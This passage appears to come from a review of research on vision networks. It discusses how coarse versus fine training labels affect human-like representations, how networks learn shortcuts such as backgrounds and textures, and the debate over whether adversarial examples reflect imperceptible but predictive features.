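Ahn, Zelinsky and Lupyan (2021), in *Use of superordinate labels yields more robust and human-like visual representations*, controlled the training more closely. They trained small convolutional networks on ImageNet pictures from 30 basic-level categories, grouped into ten superordinate categories such as mammals, fruit and vehicles. Some networks learned only the basic-level or only the superordinate labels, and others learned both in sequence.

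For each network, the table shows how well a linear classifier could identify the 30 categories from the network's features, how strongly the network's similarities correlated with brain activity in three people, and how often the network predicted which of three objects from the same group people would pick as the odd one out.

| Training labels | 30 categories | Brain activity | Odd one out, same group |
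|---|---|---|---|
| Basic only | 87% | 0.50 | 56% |
| Superordinate only | 80% | 0.42 | 59% |
| Basic, then superordinate | 85% | 0.50 | 62% |
| Superordinate, then basic | 86% | 0.54 | 62% |

The network trained on only ten broad labels still learned a lot about the 30 categories. It was the best network at predicting people's choices when all three objects came from different groups (63%, against 59% for the network trained only on basic labels), but the worst at matching brain activity. Which labels give the most human-like network therefore depends on the measure. Most of the differences in the table are uncertain. In the brain data, only the gap between the last network and the superordinate-only one was statistically significant, and the differences in the last column were not significant.

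Training order had a clearer effect on whether networks followed shape or texture. In a cue-conflict test, the network trained first on superordinate labels followed shape in 59% of the cases where it followed either shape or texture. Networks trained on only one set of labels followed texture more often.

In a further control, Ahn and colleagues first trained a network on mixed groups, such as flutes, lemons and lions together, instead of sensible ones, and then trained it on the 30 basic labels as before. At times this network recognised distorted images and matched brain activity about as well as the one first trained on the sensible groups. Part of the benefit therefore came from learning a few broad classes first, whether or not the classes made sense to people.

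### Labels made from principal components

Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, varied granularity over a much wider range while keeping the images, architecture and training recipe fixed. A program made most of the labels:

1. It passes about 1.26 million ImageNet pictures through an already trained source network and scales each list of activities to the same length.
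2. It finds the principal components of these lists, the directions along which the pictures vary most.
3. It splits all the pictures at the median of the first component, which gives two classes.
4. It splits them again at the median of the second component, which gives four classes, and continues up to six components and 64 classes.

When CLIP is the source, the first component separates natural objects from artefacts, and the second has big cats at one extreme and fruit on branches at the other. The following example uses invented scores and sets both medians to zero. A score above its component's median counts as 1, and a score below it counts as 0. The class number is twice the first digit plus the second.

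| Picture | First component | Second component | Digits | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1, 1 | 3 |
| Figs on a branch | 0.20 | −0.20 | 1, 0 | 2 |
| Sports car | −0.25 | 0.05 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| Teapot | −0.30 | −0.04 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The program applies the second split to every picture, so it also sorts cars and teapots by whether CLIP represents them as slightly more like tigers or like figs. The resulting classes are broad, but not all of them are categories that people would name.

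New networks, starting from random weights, then learned to predict these classes, using only the labels from the source network. Most were similar to AlexNet, with three seeds for each condition, and only the size of the output layer changed with the number of classes. The reference was the same network trained on ImageNet's usual 1,000 categories. Mehta and Bonner measured human alignment with representational similarity analysis. For each network, they chose the layer that scored best on one set of images, then computed its score on another.

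The study used three sets of biological data. The first contained brain scans of eight people looking at photographs of scenes, and the second contained recordings from the visual cortex of two macaques. The third came from about 4.7 million trials in which some 12,000 people picked the odd one out of three objects. The makers of that dataset had already condensed these choices into 66 numbers for each of 1,854 kinds of object.

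In the higher visual areas of both species, networks trained on as few as eight classes matched or exceeded the 1,000-class network. The gain was larger for the similarity judgements. On a set of 380 kinds of object, a network trained on eight CLIP-derived classes had a rank correlation of 0.576 with people's judgements, compared with 0.392 for the 1,000-class network. The eight-class network was also closer to people's judgements on 82% of all the kinds of object, so the result did not come from a few favourable kinds.

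Coarse labels also raised the alignment of ResNet-50, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer with the judgements, though each network was trained only once per condition. Coarse training on only ten pictures from each ImageNet category still produced better alignment than 1,000-class training on the full set. The best coarse networks scored higher than CLIP and DINOv3 themselves, but Mehta and Bonner did not test that difference for significance, and the models also differ in data and training methods.

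Early visual areas showed almost no effect. The untrained network best matched the macaques' first visual area, which suggests that the convolutional architecture accounts for most of the similarity there.

### Whether the coarse labels came from people

An eight-class label carries at most 3 bits of information, compared with about 10 for a label from ImageNet's usual 1,000 categories, but the eight-class networks did not necessarily receive less human guidance. CLIP learned from captions, and AlexNet and the supervised vision transformer learned from the 1,000 categories, so human annotation helped determine which directions were strongest in their representations. A median split along such a direction can pass some of that annotation on to a new network.

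DINOv3 is the most informative source because it learned from images without human labels. The table compares its partitions with those from the other networks and with categories higher up in WordNet. Results are relative to 1,000-class training.

| Source of the coarse labels | Higher visual areas (people) | Similarity judgements |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, AlexNet or supervised transformer, 2 to 64 classes | reaches the same level | higher for every number of classes |
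| DINOv3, 2 to 64 classes | reaches the same level | higher from 8 classes |
| WordNet, 2 to 57 classes | higher only at 57 classes | higher from 10 classes |

The DINOv3 result is good evidence that a network can reach this level of alignment without human category labels at any stage. With two or four classes, however, CLIP's partitions beat 1,000-class training on the similarity judgements, but DINOv3's did not. Human annotation may therefore matter more for the broadest divisions, but CLIP and DINOv3 differ in too many other ways to establish this.

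WordNet's categories come directly from people, yet they needed more classes than CLIP's partitions did to show an advantage. This doesn't show that human categories are worse, because WordNet's upper levels can divide the pictures very unevenly, whereas each median split divides them in half, and because Mehta and Bonner trained only one network for each level of WordNet. They also tried eight classes based on three questions about each ImageNet category: whether it is natural or manufactured, small or large, and found indoors or outdoors. A language model proposed the answers, and the researchers corrected them. These handcrafted classes gave qualitatively similar results.

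Mehta and Bonner made classes from raw pixels by shrinking each picture to 64 by 64 pixels and splitting the pictures along the principal components of the pixel values, which mostly reflect brightness and colour layout. Networks trained on these classes matched the higher visual areas less well than an untrained network did. Training on a few classes therefore produces a good match only if the classes follow something more abstract than brightness and colour layout.

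Human curation of the images may have influenced the results in every condition. The program computed the components on ImageNet, where most categories are either animals or artefacts, so a strong axis between natural and manufactured things is not surprising. DINOv3 also learned from images that people had helped to select, and curation mattered for earlier DINO models. Repeating the procedure on a less carefully selected set of images would show how much of the result depends on curation.

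### Why coarse labels help alignment and fine labels help transfer

Hong and colleagues found that finer labels produce better networks, while Mehta and Bonner found that coarser labels produce more human-like ones. Both findings can be true because the two groups measured different things. The table compares invented human judgements with the distances in two idealised networks whose last layers have collapsed completely, so that every class is equally far from every other. One network has the labels "Dalmatian", "poodle", "car" and "truck", and the other has only "dog" and "vehicle".

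| Pair | People's dissimilarity | Four labels | Two labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalmatian and poodle | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Car and truck | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Any dog and any vehicle | 9 | 1 | 1 |

The distances in the two-label network have a rank correlation of 0.98 with the human judgements. In the four-label network all the distances are equal, so they can't be ranked. But a linear classifier could separate all four classes in the four-label network, while it couldn't tell a Dalmatian from a poodle in the two-label network. Real networks do not collapse this completely.

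The transfer results show the same trade-off. Hong and colleagues trained vision transformers on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, and then fitted linear classifiers for the usual 1,000 categories. Accuracy was 81% after training on all 21,843 labels, 69% with 519 broader labels and 57% with 38. The networks trained on few labels had lost many of the distinctions between similar categories, or represented them too weakly for a linear classifier to use. This loss barely lowers alignment scores computed over hundreds of varied objects, because most pairs of objects come from different broad groups.

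Coarse labels may also have more effect on how strongly a network represents each feature than on which features it has. Mehta and Bonner repeated the comparison with human brain data using a method that can weight each of a network's features differently. The coarse networks then no longer had a clear advantage over the 1,000-class network, though they came close to it with at least eight classes and matched it by 32. This suggests that the 1,000-class network already contained most of the relevant information but represented it in different proportions.

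Mehta and Bonner argue that coarse training does more than simplify the representation learned from 1,000 classes. When they reduced the coarse and 1,000-class networks to their strongest few directions, the coarse one still matched people better. Its advantage therefore can't come only from losing the 1,000-class network's weaker directions, but it could come from a change in the relative strength of the directions that remain.

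These alignment scores don't measure whether people can recognise individual features, because quite different units can produce the same distances between images. Hong and colleagues' theory suggests that coarse labels could raise alignment while weakening recognisable features such as a Dalmatian's spots. A forced-choice test on the eight-class and 1,000-class networks would measure recognisability more directly, and Mehta and Bonner plan to release the trained networks.

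## Visible shortcuts that predict human labels

A network can learn a shortcut, such as using snow to tell huskies from wolves, even when every label is correct. People can easily see the shortcuts in the cases below, but other shortcuts are too faint to see or come from the way annotators write.

### A background that predicts the bird

In Waterbirds, a benchmark for studying this problem, a network has to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear in front of water and 95% of landbirds in front of land, but in the test set each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026, *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*).

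Suppose the training set contains 1,000 waterbirds and 1,000 landbirds. A network that labels every bird on a water background "waterbird" and every other bird "landbird" classifies 950 of each kind correctly, or 95% of the images. It misclassifies the 100 birds that appear on the opposite background, and its accuracy on the test set is 50%, the same as random guessing.

Using the background also removes most of the loss. A network that gives both answers a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69. If it gives 0.95 to the bird that matches the background, the average falls to 0.20, and the 100 exceptions account for three-quarters of that. The network could reduce the remaining loss by learning to recognise the birds or by memorising those 100 photographs, as networks do when trained on random labels.

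This problem comes from the choice of photographs. All 2,000 labels are already correct, so more careful annotators could not solve it. The choice of photographs also caused the problem in the adversarial splits of CIFAR-10, which left no exceptions in the training set.

Real networks rely partly on the bird and partly on the background. Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, trained a ResNet-18 on Waterbirds. The network correctly classified 95% of landbirds on land and 77% of waterbirds on water, but only 41% of landbirds on water and 13% of waterbirds on land. A network that relied only on the background would have scored zero on the last two groups.

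### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity from its availability. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label in the training set (95% for the background in the example). Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input and use it. A network's reliance on a feature can depend on availability as well as predictivity.

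Hermann and Lampinen tested this with lists of 32 binary numbers. Half of each list contained an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract, and the other half contained a hard one, which requires combining several numbers nonlinearly. The network relied more on the easy feature even when that feature matched the label 80% of the time and the hard one matched it 90% of the time. They measured reliance by making one feature uninformative and testing how well the network did with the other. They trained on only 256 examples, so the result may partly reflect how much data the network needs to learn the hard feature.

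One experiment trained networks on artificial images of coloured, textured shapes. When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, a probe could read colour from the trained network much better than shape. When shape and texture both predicted it, shape was easier to read. Colour was also the easiest to read from an untrained network, followed by shape and then texture, so inductive bias had made some features more available before the network saw any labels.

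Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues controlled availability more precisely. They gave each example a core value z_c and a shortcut value z_s, and combined these into an input of 100 numbers:

x = α_c z_c w_c + α_s z_s w_s

Here w_c and w_s are random directions, and α_c and α_s set how large each feature is in the input. Some reliance on a shortcut can be statistically correct, so the "shortcut bias" is the network's reliance minus that of the best possible classifier.

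When two features predicted the label equally well, networks relied more on the larger one. When the shortcut was large enough, they preferred it even though it was less predictive. This bias increased with network depth and was much smaller in networks without nonlinear steps.

They also derived when a very wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units should be more sensitive to the shortcut than to the core feature. This happens when α_s μ_s is greater than α_c μ_c, where α is the feature's size and μ rises with its predictivity. Because μ is 1.04 for a predictivity of 85% and 1.28 for 90%, the network should be more sensitive to a shortcut with 85% predictivity than to a core feature with 90% once the shortcut is about 1.24 times as large. The derivation uses several approximations and gives the direction of the bias but not its size.

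A feature is more available when it covers more of the image. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours predicted the label. It relied more on the circle when the circle was larger, even if the square was more predictive. On Waterbirds, they made the background less available by enlarging the bird, removing patches of background or removing the background's colour. The networks then recognised more of the birds on the wrong background. The labels and their correlation with the background were unchanged, so the improvement came only from the changes to the images.

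### When people and networks find different features easy

A person and a network can therefore learn different things from the same label. In *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, Qiu and Leong (2026) taught invented categories such as "modi" to 24 children aged five to seven and to a ResNet-18. Each learner saw six pairs of objects, with labels on one, three or all six pairs. Size, shape or surface pattern defined the category.

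With one labelled pair, and pairs that were easy to compare, the children averaged 100% on shape and pattern but 69% on size. The network averaged 91% on size, 68% on pattern and 53% on shape, where guessing gives 50%. The comparison is not quite equal, because the network's training also used whether the two objects in each unlabelled pair belonged to the same category, while the children only looked at them. The children also had years of visual experience. Still, when people label objects by shape, shape may not be the easiest feature for a network to learn.

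Labeling two features separately can make a network learn both. Lampinen and colleagues tested this in a network with separate outputs for an easy and a hard feature. Shifting the hidden activity along the direction for one feature reversed the network's output for that feature without affecting its output for the other, so the network relied on both.

How strongly the networks represented a feature depended on how common it was as well as how easy it was to learn. Features present in only 10% of the examples accounted for less of the networks' activity than equally difficult features present in half. In images of single objects, colour was the easiest feature to learn for both plain convolutional networks and ResNets. The plain convolutional networks also represented colour most strongly, but the ResNets represented shape most strongly.

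### Why the exceptions have little influence

Lim and colleagues explain the advantage of common groups of images through the neural tangent kernel. For two inputs x and x′, the kernel is

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

where ∇f(x) lists how much each weight affects the output for x. A large value means that a training step on one input also changes the output for the other. The kernel's eigenfunctions are patterns across the inputs that the network learns independently. The error in each pattern shrinks in proportion to e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate, t is time and λ is the pattern's eigenvalue. Patterns with large eigenvalues are the ones that the network learns first.

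A linear network's kernel depends only on the inputs. Lim and colleagues proved that when the inputs form groups, larger groups produce patterns with larger eigenvalues. The network learns patterns with larger eigenvalues first. In Waterbirds, the two largest groups are waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, so the patterns it learns first tend to follow the background.

The advantage can last after training has finished. In a simplified case, the average inputs of the groups have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The final influence of group k is then

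w_k = π_k / (v + π_k)

where π_k is the group's share of the data and v is the variance within groups. With equal numbers of the two birds, each common group has a share of 0.475 and each exceptional group 0.025. If v is 0.1, their influences are 0.83 and 0.20. If v is 0, both are 1, because the network can then fit even the small groups perfectly. Variation among the pictures is therefore what gives the common groups more influence.

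Groups in real data are not orthogonal, since waterbirds share features on any background. Lim and colleagues tested their theory on nonlinear networks and found that the leading patterns responded to the background in the Waterbirds dataset. In this theory, the labels determine how much the network needs each pattern, and the people who choose the images determine the order in which it learns them.

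### The cue-conflict test

A background lies outside the object, but networks can also rely on a part of the object that people consider secondary. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether networks recognise objects by shape or by texture. They used style transfer, a method that redraws one image in the visual style of another, to make 1,280 pictures such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and four ImageNet networks chose among 16 categories. The shape bias is

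shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People followed shape in 95.9% of these cases, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. These percentages exclude answers that matched neither object, which can be common. In a later test of ResNet-50 on such pictures, 11.7% of answers matched the shape and 48.4% matched the texture, so about 40% matched neither.

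The texture bias arises partly because texture predicts ImageNet's labels well. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues tested a modified ResNet-50 that could only combine evidence from separate patches of 9 × 9 pixels. Its five highest-ranked labels included the correct one for 70.0% of ImageNet images, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

To make texture less predictive of the label, researchers redrew every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting and kept its label. The patch-based network reached only 10.0% accuracy on the redrawn pictures, while an ordinary ResNet-50 reached 79.0%. Training on these pictures also raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. The architecture and labels were unchanged, so they cannot explain the increase. The labels still mattered in both cases, because training rewarded the use of whichever visual cue predicted them.

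### Where texture bias comes from

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) first tested whether convolutional networks have difficulty learning shape. They trained networks to classify images with conflicting shape and texture, using either shape labels or texture labels. One set of images showed large letters, each made of small copies of a different letter. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to identify the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, so their architecture does not force them to rely on texture.

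The way ImageNet pictures are cropped during training affects a network's shape bias. Usually, a program selects a random part of each picture, sometimes as little as 8% of it, and enlarges it. A small crop of a dog may contain plenty of fur but little of its outline. When Hermann, Chen and Kornblith used central crops instead, the shape bias of ResNet-50 rose from 19.5% to 28.4%. In another series of experiments, they kept random crops but made them larger, added colour distortion, blur and noise, and trained for longer. This raised the shape bias to 62.2%, although accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

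They also considered whether the labels encourage texture bias, because telling many dog breeds apart may require attention to fur. Replacing the labels with self-supervised targets reduced the bias in some cases and increased it in others, and every network still classified images by texture most of the time. This suggests that human labels are not the main cause, but the evidence is limited because they retrained the final layers as a classifier before measuring the bias. The retraining could have selected texture features from a representation that also contained shape.

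### Removing one cue at a time

The cue-conflict test measures whether shape or texture decides the answer when the two disagree, but they usually agree in ordinary photographs. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the test also skews results towards texture for networks and towards shape for people. The texture often fills the background as well as the object, and it includes colours and pieces of outline. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons of the categories, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

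Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time from 800 photographs. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges, and removed colour by converting pictures to greyscale. Twenty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose a category by name. The table shows accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

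| | Shuffled 3 × 3 | Shuffled 6 × 6 | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

The basic ResNet-50 lost most accuracy when shuffling broke up small parts of objects. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. The modern training recipe made the same architecture far less sensitive to shuffling, which supports their claim about texture bias.

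The claim that local shape matters more than texture is less certain, because the alterations differed in strength. By the team's measures, smoothing left about half of the texture, while the finer shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Even this mild smoothing reduced the basic network's accuracy by 20% and people's by only 2%. The network therefore seems to rely on texture more than people do, even if it relies on local shape more than on texture. Shuffling also creates artificial edges, and modern training may prepare a network for such damage by hiding parts of the training images.

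Part of the disagreement is over what counts as "texture". Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues count many bottles side by side as a bottle texture, and the outline of each small bottle is part of that texture. Burgert and colleagues count such outlines as local shape. A network that recognised bottles from a short piece of their outline could therefore appear biased towards texture in one study and towards shape in the other.

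A test that removes a cue can also miss a network's reliance on it. If a network can recognise a cat from either its fur or its ears, removing the fur reduces accuracy only slightly, but the network might still classify by fur when the two conflict. A complete description of a network's reliance on a cue therefore includes both the accuracy lost when the cue is removed and the network's preference when cues conflict.

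### Attempts to weaken a shortcut during training

If early learning fixed a network's preferences, keeping a shortcut unreliable at the start of training would be enough to prevent the network from relying on it later. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding a faint artificial texture to CIFAR-10 photographs and controlling the probability p that the texture matched the label. With ten classes, a texture that matches 75% of the time carries 1.7 of the label's 3.3 bits of information, while one that matches 10% of the time carries none.

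After this first stage of training, the researchers tested the networks on pictures whose texture belonged to the wrong class. Networks trained with p = 0.10 named the object in 31% of the pictures and the texture's class in 7%. With p = 0.75, they named the object in 9% and the texture's class in 75%. But the benefit of the lower p disappeared quickly. After one further pass through images with a highly predictive texture, the networks that had started with p = 0.10 named the texture's class in 83% of the test pictures, and after 48 passes they did so in all of them. Making the images less clear at the start did not help either if the texture still predicted the label.

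The training procedure also affects how strongly a network relies on a shortcut. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) trained networks to sort coloured digits into two groups. The networks learned the colour first and the digits' shapes later. With the labels unchanged, adding noise to the images increased the shortcut bias, and using fewer images in each training step reduced it.

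Gowda and colleagues tried to add information to the labels. Their explicit method encodes a description of each class with a language model, then trains the vision network so that similarities between images match similarities between the descriptions. Their implicit method passes the image features through a fixed part of a language model before classification. On the Waterbirds dataset, accuracy for waterbirds on land rose from 12.5% to only 18.2% with the explicit method and 20.2% with the implicit one.

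It is also unclear how much of this gain comes from language. Waterbirds has two classes, so the explicit method receives just one number from the language model, the similarity between the two descriptions. Training with an arbitrary number in its place would show whether the meaning of the descriptions matters. The implicit method used a different optimiser from the baseline, which could itself have changed the result.

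### Shortcuts in the output and features in the hidden layers

A network that misclassifies a waterbird on land as a landbird may still represent the bird correctly. Suppose its last hidden layer has a bird unit b, which is +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, and a background unit g, which is +1 for water and −1 for land. The network outputs "waterbird" when the score 0.5b + 1.5g is positive. For a waterbird on land, the score is 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, so the network outputs "landbird" even though b has the correct value.

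*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) proposes correcting this by retraining only the output weights, with the hidden layers kept fixed, on a small set in which both birds appear equally often on both backgrounds. The background doesn't predict the label in that set, so the weight on g falls towards zero while the weight on b stays positive. The method needs some extra annotation, because balancing the set requires knowing each image's background.

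Park and colleagues ran the opposite experiment, training simple classifiers on fixed features from seven sources, including DINOv2, CLIP and the raw pixels. When the added texture carried no information about the label during training, the classifiers named the object in 57% of pictures where object and texture conflicted, and followed the texture in 5%. When the texture predicted the label perfectly, they named the object in 11% and followed the texture in 86%. The features came from the same sources in both cases, so the difference arose entirely in the final classifier's weights.

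Retraining the last layer can work only if the hidden layers contain the useful feature in a form a linear classifier can extract. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied the method to medical data. They found that it can improve accuracy on the worst-affected groups but that the networks remain susceptible to spurious correlations.

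Hermann and Lampinen's experiments with binary lists show how the method could fail completely. When their network relied on the easy feature, a linear probe could not reliably recover the hard one from the last hidden layer, and nonlinear probes did little better. New output weights could not make such a network use the hard feature, which it would have to learn in its earlier layers from examples where the easy feature predicts the label less well.

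## Predictive patterns that people cannot see

People can look at the pictures to check whether a network relies on the water behind a duck, but some features are too faint to see. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Buckner (2020) describes a well-known case in which researchers changed the pixels in a photograph of a panda by an amount that people can't notice, and a network then labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. An image altered in this way to cause an error is called an adversarial example.

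In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed that the altered pixels often imitate patterns that predict the labels of ordinary photographs. Many researchers had instead attributed such errors to accidents of training, such as overfitting to noise in the training images. The paper's experiments test the strong form of the claim that human labels make networks use the features humans use. If the proposal is right, correct human labels can teach a network to use features that no annotator saw.

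### Useful features and robust features

Suppose there are two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as a function f that computes a number from an image x, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

Here E is the average over images and their labels. The feature is robustly useful if it still agrees with the label after an adversary has altered every image in the worst possible way, using only changes δ from an allowed set Δ:

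E[min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second, even for γ = 0. In these experiments, the allowed changes are too small for people to notice.

In an invented example, an image consists of two numbers. The first describes a clearly visible shape and is +1 or −1. The second describes a faint pattern and is +0.01 or −0.01. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) derives a formula that, for features like these, reduces to usefulness minus ε/σ, where ε is the largest allowed change and σ is the number's standard deviation. The results for ε = 0.03 are as follows.

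| | Visible shape | Faint pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the label | 90% of images | 95% of images |
| Usefulness | 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 | 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 |
| ε/σ | 0.03 | 3 |
| Robust usefulness | 0.77 | −2.10 |

The best classifier for unaltered images relies on the faint pattern and is right 95% of the time. But an adversary can change +0.01 to −0.02, which makes this classifier always wrong.

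A real network might be slow to learn from one such small number, since networks tend to rely more on larger features. But a photograph has thousands of pixels, and many weak patterns can add up. When Goh separated trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10, individual patterns of fine detail were less useful and less robust than coarse ones, but combining many fragile patterns produced a single feature that was useful but non-robust.

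### Images rebuilt from a network's features

Ilyas and colleagues started with two networks trained on the correct CIFAR-10 labels. One had ordinary training. The other had adversarial training, in which a program alters each training image to raise the loss before the network learns from it. They then used each network to build a new training set:

1. They took a training image, such as a dog, and a second training image chosen at random.
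2. They adjusted the pixels of the second image until it produced nearly the same activity as the dog in the network's last hidden layer.
3. They gave the result the label "dog".

The second image's original content is unrelated to the label, so it can't help a new network, but the features that the first network computes for the dog can. When the adversarially trained network guided the changes, the new images visibly matched their labels. When the ordinary network guided them, the images still looked mostly like the second image, so the labels seemed wrong.

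The table shows how well new networks did on the normal CIFAR-10 test images and on the same images after an attack that changed each image by at most 0.25 in total. Training was ordinary except in the second row.

| Training set | Normal test images | Attacked test images |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 95.3% | 4.5% |
| Original images, adversarial training | 90.8% | 82.5% |
| Rebuilt with the adversarially trained network | 85.4% | 48.2% |
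| Rebuilt with the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% |

The third row shows that changing only the images can make a network less fragile. The last row is more surprising: a network trained on images that looked mislabelled reached 87.7% accuracy on correctly labelled photographs. The results were the same when the new network had a different architecture, so the images did not simply encode the first network's weights.

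### Images whose labels look wrong

In a second pair of datasets, Ilyas and colleagues made the changes themselves imperceptible. They chose a target class t for each image x and searched for the altered image x′ that minimised

L(x′, t), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

where L is the loss of an ordinary trained network. Each altered image then received the label t. On CIFAR-10 the limit ε was 0.5. Spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in an image, this would change each by less than 1% of its range.

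The target class was random in one dataset and always the next class in the list in the other, so cat images were labeled "deer" and dog images "frog". Ilyas and colleagues trained new networks on these images and labels, then tested them on unaltered photographs with the correct labels. They did the same for nine groups of ImageNet classes, such as dogs, birds and insects.

| Training labels | CIFAR-10 | Nine ImageNet groups |
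|---|---|---|
| Correct | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |
| Guessing | 10% | 11% |

The "next class" result is the stronger evidence. Every visible feature in that dataset goes with the wrong label, so a network that learned only from what people can see would call a normal cat a deer and get every test image wrong. Instead, the network classified 43.7% of the images correctly and assigned the next class to only 16.2%. It must have learned to recognise deer from the faint changes, which could only help with real deer if photographs of deer contain similar patterns. The people who labelled the deer could not see these patterns, but the first network learned to use them from those labels.

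As a control, Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to guide the changes. The new network classified 5.8% of the test images correctly and assigned 65.5% to the next class, as expected if it had learned from visible features.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, points out that the same method also works in reverse. If someone altered the training images imperceptibly and left all the labels correct, annotators would find nothing wrong with the dataset, but a network trained on it should classify 43.7% of test images as the previous class, labeling cats as birds, for example.

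### Faint traces of visible features

The journal *Distill* invited other researchers to examine the results. According to *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), Goh and Nakkiran were both initially sceptical, but each independently reproduced the main experiment.

In *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), Goh asked whether imperceptible changes could carry faint traces of features that people do use. Suppose a visible feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the adversary can shift it by 0.1. If the new labels are random, the feature starts out unrelated to them, and shifting it by 0.1 towards each new label creates a weak correlation that a network could learn from. If the new labels are always the opposite of the true ones, the correlation starts at −1 and rises only to −0.9, so a network that relied on the feature would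 misclassify ordinary images.

The measurements fit this account. A linear classifier using only ten robust features got 23.5% of normal test images right when trained on the random-target dataset, but only 6.8%, worse than guessing, when trained on the next-class dataset. Some of the 63.3% accuracy in the table above probably comes from visible features, but the 43.7% does not.

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the experiment on five sets of medical images. Networks trained on altered images classified unaltered tissue slides with 59.2% accuracy, where guessing gives 11%, and detected pneumonia with 81.6% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. They used only random targets, so part of this accuracy may also come from faint traces of visible features.

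### Learning from another network's mistakes

Another objection is that the new networks may have learned indirectly from correct labels, even though they were never given any. The network that guided the changes had been trained on correct labels, and its mistakes could pass on what it had learned. *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that this can happen with unaltered photographs. Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes, used it to label the training images, and kept only the 18,768 images that it labeled incorrectly. A new network trained on these images and their wrong labels classified 49.7% of the test images correctly.

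Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept in *Discussion and Author Responses* that features pass from one network to the other in both experiments. For example, a half-trained network might label a horse on grass a "frog" because of the green background, and a new network could learn from this label to associate green with frogs. They add that learning from human annotators works the same way. The reply seems right, but Wallace's result narrows what the experiments prove. A network can learn from wrong labels through visible features, such as a green background, so this learning alone is not evidence of invisible features. The evidence for invisible features is that the changes were too small to see and that visible features pointed to the wrong class.

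### Adversarial examples without useful features

Nakkiran showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful pattern at all. He altered images to fool one network while keeping ten others, trained on the same task, at the correct answer. The search minimised

L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y)

where f is the network under attack, the fᵢ are the ten others, t is the wrong class and y the true one. With ordinary adversarial examples, 82.5% also fooled a newly trained network. With Nakkiran's, 1.7% did. He then used them to build a next-class dataset. A network trained on it got 2.8% of normal test images right and gave the next class on 70.8%, so it had learned only from visible features.

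His replication with ordinary adversarial examples was also less clear-cut than the original. When he limited the total change to an image, the new network was right on 33.2% of test images and gave the next class on 27.3%. When he limited the change to each pixel instead, the figures were 23.7% and 40.4%. Networks can evidently learn the invisible patterns even when visible ones are available, but they do not always rely on the invisible ones more.

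Wrong labels can also make a network fragile even when the images contain no fragile pattern. Nakkiran generated 10,000 images that were all black or all white, apart from slight noise, and mislabelled 10% of them. A simple rule separates the two kinds even if every pixel changes by 0.9. A ResNet-18 learned such a rule at first. Once it had memorised the wrong labels, changing each pixel by 0.01 could reverse its prediction on almost every test image.

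Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. Their argument requires only that some do.

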